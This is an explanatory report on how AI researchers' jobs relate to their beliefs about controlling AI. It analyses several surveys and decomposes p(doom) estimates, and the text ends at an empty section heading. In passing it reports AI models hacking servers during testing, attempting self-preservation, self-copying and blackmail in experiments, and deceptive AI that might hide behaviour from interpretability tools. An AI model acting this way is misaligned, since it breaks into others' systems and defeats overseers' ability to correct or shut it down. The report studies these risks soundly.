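# How researchers' roles shape their beliefs about whether AI systems are controllable

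## What does it mean to believe that AI is controllable, and whose beliefs are being compared?

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether humans will be able to control it as it grows more capable. The worry dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control from people. It returned to the news in September 2026, with warnings from people at the companies that build the most capable systems. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had said he was resigning and put the chance that AI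 causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), computer scientists at the University of Chicago and Northwestern University urged caution but called fears of an imminent threat largely exaggerated.

People who argue about "control" are often answering different questions. We therefore need to be clear about what the word means before testing the impression, which stories like these can give, that researchers' beliefs depend on their jobs, with those in companies alarmed and those in universities calm.

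### Control and loss of control

An AI system is controllable if people can keep it doing what they intend and can correct or stop it when it does not. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions.

Writers define control differently. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that much of the literature discusses losing control without first defining control. In their account, control comes in levels and depends on who is supposed to have it, so a developer may be able to correct a model that its users cannot. They also distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to secure what people care about, such as a reliable food supply.

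Official definitions differ on whether loss of control has to be permanent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which doesn't rule out regaining that ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

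In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions of loss of control, found no consensus and proposed a scale instead. The lowest level, "deviation", causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, as with human extinction. Two researchers who expect the same future may therefore seem to disagree, because one who has deviation in mind can say that loss of control has already happened, while one who has extinction in mind can call it far-fetched.

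*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive from active loss of control. The loss is passive when people hand important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or trust, and active when AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. The debate over whether AI can "escape" is about active loss of control.

### Four claims under one word

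Even with the definition fixed, "AI is controllable" can stand for at least four claims.

The simplest form of the belief that AI is controllable is that people can always switch an AI system off. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about a very similar statement. Whether people can switch a system off depends on where it is running and who can reach the machines. A system that could copy itself to other computers would survive if any one of them were switched off, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists self-replication among the capabilities that matter for loss of control.

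Another claim is that future AI will be a tool with no goals of its own. Alignment researchers argue that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off. They call this argument instrumental convergence. It does not apply to systems without goals, but the absence of goals would not guarantee control. Such a system can still be too unpredictable to steer, and a person with bad intentions could instruct an obedient system to undermine other people's control.

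Another claim is that researchers will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, before dangerous systems arrive. Whether someone believes this depends heavily on when they expect those systems, as well as on how hard they think the problem is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers how hard the alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI, which doesn't capture the timing. A researcher who thinks alignment is only moderately hard but expects dangerous systems in two years may be more pessimistic than one who thinks it is extremely hard but expects them in fifty.

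The broadest claim is that loss of control is unlikely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires AI systems that have the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Someone who doubts any one of these conditions can therefore consider loss of control unlikely. The sceptics described in the report offer two separate arguments: that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and prevent it. Only the second argument depends on confidence in human control.

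A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton thinks an emergency off-switch will not work in the long run, according to the Ukrainian-language article *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»* in Дзеркало тижня. He instead places his hope in alignment, in the form of AI that loves people more than itself. An engineer might hold the opposite views, expecting advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation but trusting monitoring and off-switches to contain them. A single score for "optimism about control" would rate the two similarly.

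### Present systems and more capable ones

The meaning of each claim also depends on which system it is about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of losing control in its strict sense. In July, as Veiga recounts, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails. These incidents look like deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. They are fair evidence that developers do not fully control their current systems, but much weaker evidence about systems that would outdo people at planning and persuasion, and whose work human overseers might be unable to check.

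Public statements often mix claims about what AI can do with claims about whether people can control it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who founded AMI Labs after serving as Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed AI takeover as science fiction at an event in Seoul in October 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports several reasons he gave. He said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, which is a claim about capability, and that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is a claim about controlling present systems. He also expected progress to be gradual, with no sudden arrival of an AI that could dominate people. An opponent could accept all his remarks about present systems and still think that future systems will be uncontrollable.

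### Three overlapping roles

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general AI models. A training engineer builds, trains or improves AI models as their daily work. An alignment researcher works mainly on making AI systems pursue intended goals and stay correctable, whether inside or outside a company. An outside academic is a university researcher in AI or a related field who does not work for a frontier AI company.

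These labels overlap because "alignment researcher" describes the purpose of the work and "outside academic" describes the employer. A professor who studies alignment is both. An alignment researcher at Anthropic may spend most days training models to test a safety technique, while a training engineer trains models for a different reason. Field's survey let respondents pick only one description of their current work (academic researcher, industry engineer or researcher, or AI safety researcher), so its data don't show who fit more than one.

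Most surveys are coarser still and record only "industry" or "academia", the comparison Grace and colleagues report. "Industry" includes engineers who train frontier models, alignment researchers at the same companies and specialists who improve product recommendations for retailers. Averaging across such a mixed group can hide a real difference. Suppose one industry respondent in ten trains frontier models, and these engineers put the chance of losing control 20 percentage points lower than everyone else in industry does. They would lower the industry average by only 2 points. A survey that finds industry and academia in agreement therefore gives little information about what engineers who train frontier models believe.

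### Why p(doom) is a poor measure of belief about control

The number that people quote most often in these debates is the existential risk estimate, informally p(doom): a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. It looks like a measure of how far someone trusts human control. For catastrophes that come about through loss of control, however, it is a product of three probabilities:

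P(people build advanced AI) × P(control fails, given that) × P(catastrophe, given that)

Only the middle factor is a belief about controllability. The factor before it concerns capability, and the last one concerns how much damage an uncontrolled system would do and whether people could recover. The table uses three invented researchers as examples.

| Researcher's outlook | People build advanced AI | Control fails | Catastrophe follows | Existential risk estimate |
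|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects advanced AI, mostly trusts control | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Doubts that advanced AI will come, distrusts control | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Expects advanced AI, distrusts control | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 27% |

The two researchers who answer 4.5% would look identical in a survey, though one thinks control failure is six times as likely as the other does. The two who distrust control hold the same view of it, but their estimates differ by a factor of six, entirely because they have different expectations about capability. Nobody can infer a researcher's view of control from the total alone. If catastrophe follows half of all control failures, an estimate of 4.5% fits any probability of control failure from 9%, for a person certain that advanced AI is coming, to 100%, for a person who gives it a 9% chance.

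A time limit makes an estimate harder to interpret, because the capability factor then becomes the chance that advanced AI arrives before the deadline. Coxon's 10% for the next decade could come from near-certainty that advanced AI will arrive and a 20% chance that control fails (1 × 0.2 × 0.5), or from a 25% chance that it will arrive and an 80% chance that control fails (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5).

The definition of control failure also affects the probabilities researchers report. If the definition includes failures that people can recover from, a researcher might give a probability of 0.6 for control failure and 0.5 for catastrophe if control fails. If the same researcher counts only irreversible failures, and regards all of them as catastrophes, the probabilities become 0.3 and 1. The overall probability of catastrophe from control failure is 0.3 in both cases, but the researcher's reported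 doubt about control has halved.

The formula also leaves out catastrophes in which control never fails, such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. A general question about extinction from AI includes those catastrophes, but its median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 5%, against 10% when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause. Different respondents answered the two versions, and one cause cannot be more likely than all causes together, so the answers partly reflect how the questions were worded.

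### Three explanations, and what a good test would need

If people in different roles hold different beliefs about control, three main effects could explain the difference. A selection effect occurs when people with different beliefs enter a role, leave it or answer surveys about it at different rates. An exposure effect occurs when what people see, read or discuss in a role changes their beliefs. An incentive effect occurs when pay, funding, career or reputation influences what people believe, or only what they say.

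To find out whether role matters, a researcher would have to ask every group the same questions at the same time, because opinion in this field changes so quickly. In the 2022 round of the survey that Grace and colleagues run, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 round, that date was 2047. Anyone who compared academics from the 2022 round with engineers from the 2023 round could have mistaken the 13-year difference for an effect of working in industry.

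The comparison also has to hold beliefs about capability fixed. The simplest way is to build the assumption into the question, as in "If AI systems better than people at nearly every task existed, how likely is it that people would become unable to correct or stop them?" Grace and colleagues similarly ask respondents to assume that such machines will exist and then say how good or bad the long-run result will be. This removes differences in beliefs about capability, but the answers still combine failures of control with every other way things could go well or badly.

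The test would also need enough people in each role, and general samples include few alignment researchers. About 9% of Field's respondents, roughly ten people, described themselves as safety researchers. Answers to the off-switch statement had a standard deviation of about 1.3 on a five-point scale. With ten people and that much spread, the margin of error on a group's average is about 0.9 points in either direction, so only a very large gap between groups would be detectable.

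Finally, someone would have to follow people as they change jobs. A single survey can show that alignment researchers doubt control more than others do, but not whether the doubt came before the job. Grace and colleagues raise the same difficulty about respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, since their worry may have been the result of that thinking or the reason for it. Repeated interviews would help distinguish the explanations. If people who join alignment teams were already doubtful a year earlier and did not change afterwards, selection explains the gap. If their doubts grew after they joined, while those of similar colleagues who stayed in their jobs did not, the new role changed something. The comparison needs those colleagues because a month like September 2026 can shift everyone's opinion at once. Telling exposure from incentives would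 also require comparing what people say in public with what they answer anonymously, since a salary can change what someone says about control without changing what they believe.

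## Do alignment researchers doubt control more than other AI researchers?

Alignment researchers appear much less confident than other AI researchers that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, although the most direct evidence comes from only about seven alignment researchers. Field asked AI experts how far they agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. The groups gave nearly the same answers when asked whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. People who work on AI risk also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, despite their shared doubt that AIs can always be turned off.

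### How Field ran the survey

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Field also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in ERA:AI, an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Field ran the survey as a fellow there, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

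The statements came from interviews with AI experts in 2022, in which Vael Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of these interviews, then reworded the top nine as short statements. Some support worries about AI and others dismiss them. Respondents rated all nine before and after reading a short passage about AI, which changed their opinions little, if at all.

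The table gives the average ratings for seven of the statements, with their wording slightly shortened. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
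| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

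People in industry were a little more inclined than academics to see future AI as a tool but a little less inclined to trust the off switch, so neither group was consistently more confident in control. Safety researchers differed from both groups on most rows of the table, especially on whether people overstate the risks, but every group leaned towards agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People in industry disagreed most with the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86 against 2.14 for safety researchers.

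### How many people stand behind the averages

One of Field's charts labels the groups as 73 academics, 18 people in industry, 10 safety researchers and 9 others. These counts don't match the percentages Field gives, which are 66.3% academic, 16.3% industry, 9.3% AI safety and 8.1% other. No division of 111 people produces all four percentages, but groups of 57, 14, 8 and 7 people, 86 in total, match them to one decimal place.

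The same chart shows when respondents wanted people to build AGI, and its bars also fit the smaller groups. In the industry group, 36% favoured building AGI as fast as possible. That matches 5 people out of 14, but no whole number out of 18 rounds to 36%. Some respondents probably quit before reaching the question about their work, which would explain the smaller groups. Only 87 of the 111 reached the final third of the survey.

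The averages for safety researchers suggest that one more person is missing. All nine averages match a whole number divided by seven (1.29 is 9/7, 2.57 is 18/7 and 3.71 is 26/7), so seven safety researchers probably rated the statements. This is an inference from rounded figures, and Field's labels give larger groups.

The group is so small that its average nearly determines the individual ratings. Seven ratings of at least 1 can add up to 9 in only two ways: five 1s and two 2s, or six 1s and one 3. If the inference is right, at least five of the seven strongly disagreed that people can always turn AI off, and none agreed.

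A gap between two averages can also arise by luck, because another sample of the same size would have contained different people. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, with a standard deviation of s in their answers, it is:

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Field reports an overall standard deviation of 1.32 for the off-switch statement. With 57 academics and 7 safety researchers, the standard error of the difference between the group means is 1.32 × √(1/57 + 1/7), or about 0.53. The groups differ by 1.64 points, roughly three standard errors. If academics and safety researchers in general held the same view, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in several hundred samples.

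The gap between the 57 academics and the 14 people in industry is 0.22 points. The standard error is 1.32 × √(1/57 + 1/14), or about 0.39, so the gap is about half a standard error, and chance would produce one at least that large more than half the time. Using Field's larger group sizes, the two gaps are about 3.7 and 0.6 standard errors, which lead to the same conclusions.

The next table shows the same calculation for the four statements most closely related to control, using each statement's overall standard deviation. A gap of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence of any difference.

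| Statement | Academics and safety researchers: gap, in standard errors | Academics and industry: gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 0.9 | 0.0 |

These figures account for chance but not for how Field found the respondents. Most of the safety researchers had gone through the same fellowship, so they had passed the same selection process and may have discussed these questions with each other. Seven people who had taken alignment jobs independently at seven different organisations might have agreed less.

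Another problem is that about nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not answer. Field suspects that those already interested in AI safety were more likely to respond. If so, the academics who answered were more worried than academics in general, and the real gap between academics and safety researchers is larger than the survey found.

### Whether the gap is about control

The off-switch statement doesn't specify which AIs "our AIs" refers to, and safety researchers in Field's sample expected more from AI than the other groups did. They were more inclined than academics to think that existing methods can produce AGI (by 1.17 points) and less inclined to think that AGI is too far away to worry about (by 1.32 points). Both gaps are about two and a half standard errors. Some of the disagreement over the off switch may therefore be about AI's capabilities.

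The statement about self-preservation comes closer to holding capability fixed, because it refers to "sufficiently advanced AIs". Here the difference between safety researchers and academics falls to 0.36 points, and academics and people in industry have nearly the same average. About half of all respondents agreed with the statement. The sample is too small to prove that the groups think alike, since the answers are compatible with a true gap of a full point. But they do suggest that belief in self-preserving AI isn't limited to alignment researchers.

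Different expectations about capability may account for much of the off-switch gap. Alternatively, the groups may agree about the drive but disagree about whether it would matter. An academic might expect an advanced system to resist shutdown and still expect the people with access to the power supply to be able to shut it down. Safety researchers who accept the argument from instrumental convergence may also have hesitated to agree because, in the full statement, the drives emerge "spontaneously", whereas in that argument a system would protect itself as a means to some other goal. A question that specified the system's abilities and where it runs would help to separate these explanations.

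Field's survey, published in January 2025, also predates some relevant evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances, models have tried to preserve themselves, tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control, and engaged in blackmail. It treats these behaviours as possible early warnings of loss of control. Field's question would now be partly about observed behaviour, and the answers in every group could have changed.

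The statement also includes the word "always", so a person who thinks the off switch would work 99 times in 100 should disagree with it, and a cautious person might disagree strongly. The average of 1.29 shows that these safety researchers rejected complete trust in the off switch, but it doesn't measure how often they expect the switch to fail.

The gap was even clearer for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. But responses to it are a poorer measure of belief about control because they also depend on expectations about capability and misuse, as estimates of existential risk do.

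### The "controllable tool" and the "uncontrollable agent"

Field concludes that AI experts hold two distinct worldviews. People with the "controllable tool" view compare AI to other software, expect it to have no goals of its own, trust that people can switch it off, and think others overstate the risks. They tend to want AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They see future AI as more like a species than a tool, and are more likely to work in safety research. The tool view was more common among people who knew little of the AI safety literature.

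Field found these clusters by calculating the correlation between each pair of statements. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the other. Field linked two statements in a network when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant at the 5% level. The three statements about tools, the off switch and overstated risk formed one group, and the two about self-preservation and concern formed another. Field then named each group as a perspective.

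The method sorts statements, so it doesn't show that the respondents fall into two camps. The same network would appear if experts ranged from very trusting to very doubtful with most near the middle, because the more trusting ones would agree more with all three "tool" statements. The correlation threshold of 0.25 is also fairly low, since at that level the answers to one statement account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other.

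Many of Field's respondents did not fit neatly into either view. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, a "tool" belief, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, an "agent" belief. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the public debate exaggerates a real danger could reasonably hold both beliefs.

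The labels also combine beliefs about whether AI will have goals with beliefs about whether people can control it. The industry group leaned towards the tool view on goals, at 3.50, and slightly away from it on the off switch, at 2.71. With 14 people, neither average is far enough from the midpoint to mean much, but the two positions are compatible, since people might be unable to control an AI even if it has no goals.

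Respondents' ratings of the off-switch statement varied about as much with whether and when they wanted AGI built as with their work. Those who wanted people to build it soon averaged 3.4, and those who wanted nobody ever to build it averaged 1.8. On the reconstruction above, five academics and one person from industry chose "never". Of the eight safety researchers, six answered "eventually, but not soon" and two answered "soon". The people who doubted the off switch thus included some outside AI safety who opposed AGI altogether and some safety researchers who wanted people to build it later.

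### How far people who work on AI risk agree with one another

The seven safety researchers in Field's survey were nearly unanimous about the off switch. In larger surveys, people who work on AI risk instead estimated the probability of outcomes, and their answers ranged from near 0% to near 100%.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 attendees who allowed the organisers to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or higher.

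Doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive can explain little of that spread. The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033 and the latest was 2045, decades before 2100. People who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25. Of the three probabilities that make up an existential risk estimate, nearly everyone at the Summit would put the one for capability close to 1, at least for AI of that level. They must disagree mostly about how likely control is to fail, how bad the result would be and what else could go wrong.

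However, attendees interpreted the question in different ways. The question does not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of indirect dangers, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. A third did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

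Attendees addressed control more directly in the essays they wrote for the meeting, and they disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in models trained by reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Others thought that current models are already misaligned in ways that would threaten human existence if the models were more capable. They also disagreed about whether having AI do the alignment research is a real strategy or only a hope. An earlier survey found more agreement on a related point. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported that alignment researchers did not think their field was on track to solve alignment. A researcher can hold that view and still expect things to turn out well, if help from AI or slower development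 gets the problem solved in time.

Many attendees were as worried about who would control AI as about whether it could be controlled. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, attendees wanted slightly less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected highly capable AI by 2032 leaned towards more. This average is weak evidence of growing confidence in control. One critic pointed out that the question was ambiguous, because anyone who assumed a fixed budget had to choose less effort for something.

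The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by prominent members of that circle, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. The critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One organiser replied that the description of the guests was fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the essays had mattered so much. The organiser said that attendees' votes had decided which essays were most prominent, that many attendees had thought about the questions long before, and that many had probably answered before doing the reading. The organiser still accepted that the effect was real.

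The objection applies more to the median than to the spread. People who think AI poses little danger seldom become leaders in AI safety, so the Summit's 25% cannot represent AI researchers in general. But if the organisers did choose guests who think alike, disagreement across the field is probably wider than the range among those guests.

### Panels and polls in 2026

One argument for control is that people will be able to inspect an AI system and catch it misbehaving, even if they cannot trust it. In July 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested opinion on part of that argument. It asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to rate 15 statements about alignment, nearly all of which a panel of 14 researchers had already rated in private. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh belong to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group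 that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. The readers cast 1,444 votes, an average of just under 100 per statement.

CaML's follow-up report, *what is the alignment community thinking*, compares the two groups. Among the readers, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. The panel was split, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. For 14 people that gives a standard error of about 0.7, so the panel's average was barely distinguishable from neutral. One panellist thought AIs would succeed in hiding such behaviour only if developers trained them under strong pressure to do so or gave them great influence over training, including the training of their successors. Another expected an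 arms race between the tools and the models.

The panel was a poor sample of alignment researchers, so its answers don't establish that specialists trust the tools more than interested readers do. One reader of the results counted about five members who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and another who focused on astronomical suffering. CaML accepted the criticism. The panel's interests affected its answers. It leaned towards saying that extra work on AI is worth more when it aims to prevent vast suffering than when it aims to prevent existential catastrophe (+1.2), while the readers leaned against this by the same amount. None of the 14 panel members gave Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI as an affiliation.

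A reader who declined to take part also told CaML that the questions were too vague, and that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how terms were defined. CaML replied that more precise questions might put people off. Two voters could both agree with the interpretability statement if one thinks deceptive AIs will sometimes hide and the other thinks they will nearly always hide, though they differ greatly over how much protection the tools offer.

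### Differences by employer

Researchers on AI risk disagreed just as widely before the current generation of models. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey of 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The median respondent gave a combined probability of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursued goals that people did not intend, and the other 50% to war, deliberate misuse and everything else.

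For a researcher with that view, about half of an existential risk estimate has nothing to do with AI escaping control. Answers varied greatly. The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 6, and the median was 2.

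Rob Bensinger ran a survey in May 2021 that allows a comparison between employers. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about alignment, and sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI. Forty-four answered. One of the questions was nearly about control: how likely was it that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended? The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

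| Employer | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 70% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 21% |
| Not given | 35% | 45% |
| All named employers except MIRI | 26% | 28% |

The medians at MIRI and OpenAI differ by 44 percentage points, though both groups studied long-term AI risk. Only five people said they worked at MIRI, so its exact figures are unreliable, but the direction of the difference is hard to attribute to chance. If a survey had recorded all these people as "alignment researchers", its average would have depended on how many MIRI staff replied. The table can't show whether selection or exposure explains the difference.

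Respondents' comments help separate their views on control from their views on capability. One who gave a probability of only 2% explained that this did not reflect doubt about AGI, which they thought was about 94% likely to arrive. That respondent must have trusted people to keep AI doing roughly what they intended, or expected little lasting harm when it did not. Another, who answered 96%, thought the people deploying AI might not even care about the danger.

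Bensinger had also overestimated how much the field agreed. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a permanent and drastic loss of value because the field failed to solve a technical safety problem. In 2021, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations who answered a similar question (58%) put the chance above 10%. Bensinger thought opinion had partly shifted since 2017, but also that the prediction had been too confident.

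The two surveys suggest how much a result can depend on method. The 2020 survey also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and the median was 10%. Nine months later Bensinger's median was 30%, even though his question left out most deliberate misuse, which should have lowered the answers. MIRI staff made up a larger share of Bensinger's respondents, but the median among people at other named employers was still 26%. Bensinger suspected that the format mattered too. The 2020 survey listed fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal, whereas Bensinger asked respondents to enter their own number. Because two surveys of overlapping communities differed by 20 points within a year, a similar gap between alignment researchers in one survey and academics in another is only weak evidence that their roles matter.

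The 2026 surveys do not repeat Bensinger's breakdown. The Summit's organisers published one pooled set of answers, and CaML's panel was too small and too unusual to divide by employer. The surveys therefore do not show whether alignment researchers inside frontier AI companies now trust control more than independent ones do.

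## Do large surveys find a gap between industry and academia?

AI researchers in industry and academia give about the same probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, according to the largest survey that asked both groups. But people in industry put slightly more weight on good outcomes from advanced AI, and they more often think the public worries too much about the risks. These results come from much larger samples than Field's, in which only about 14 people worked in industry. However, none of them measures belief about control separately, and the samples probably include few people who train frontier models.

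### How AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For the October 2023 survey, published in a journal in October 2025, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). Of the 20,066 people they emailed, 18,459 had working addresses, and 2,778 of those (15%) answered at least one question. They offered each person $50 or an equivalent donation, after a pilot in which the offer clearly raised the response rate. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part.

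They also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was in where people worked. The share of respondents who worked in industry was only 61% of the share among non-respondents. This would distort a comparison of the two sectors if the people in industry who did not reply held different views from those who did, for example because the busiest or most cautious company researchers stayed away. The shortage alone would not distort it, because each sector's median comes only from its own members.

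Respondents answered two kinds of question about catastrophe. In the first, they assumed that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives the medians for each sector, which need not add up to 100%.

| Long-run outcome | Industry | Academia |
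|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | 5% |

In the other question, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each saw one of three versions, which concerned AI advances in general, AI advances within the next 100 years, or human inability to control advanced AI. The median was again 5% in both sectors. It varied more with other characteristics of the respondents. The median was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. Among people who had thought a lot about the question, it was 9%.

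The small difference in optimism may be due to chance. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic factors were not significantly associated with what respondents expected of high-level machine intelligence. The exceptions they describe are gender and region of study.

### What a median of 5% can hide

Comparing medians can miss differences between two groups when most people answer in round numbers. Across the whole sample, about 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, 20% gave a probability from 5% up to 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. A sector's median will stay at about 5% unless half of its respondents answer below 5% or half answer 10% or more.

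The equal medians in the survey rule out a very large gap between the sectors, but they are compatible with a moderate one. Suppose that 49% of people in industry answered below 5%, 20% answered exactly 5% and 31% answered 10% or more, while 31% of academics answered below 5%, 20% answered exactly 5% and 49% answered 10% or more. Both medians would be 5%, although academics would be far more likely to see a substantial risk.

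Medians can also exaggerate a small difference. In the general version of the extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. In the version about human inability to control AI, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. The median doubled because the share giving at least 10% rose by four points, which took it past half. With 1,321 people answering the general version and 661 the control version, four points is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could account for much of the difference. Respondents did not necessarily think that extinction from this one cause was twice as likely as extinction from all causes.

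Even if everyone in both sectors gave the same estimate of existential risk, the sectors could still hold different views of control, because some catastrophes involve no loss of control. For example, an academic and an industry researcher could both estimate a 5% risk, with the academic attributing 4 percentage points to people misusing obedient AI and 1 to AI escaping control, and the industry researcher attributing 1 to misuse and 4 to escape.

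The version of the extinction question that mentions human inability to control AI would allow a better comparison. Grace and colleagues report one median per sector without separating the three versions, but they have published the anonymised answers, so other researchers could make the comparison. It would be rough, because if about a fifth of the 661 people who answered that version worked in industry, a gap between the sectors in the share answering 10% or more would need to be around 10 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

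### How hard researchers think alignment is

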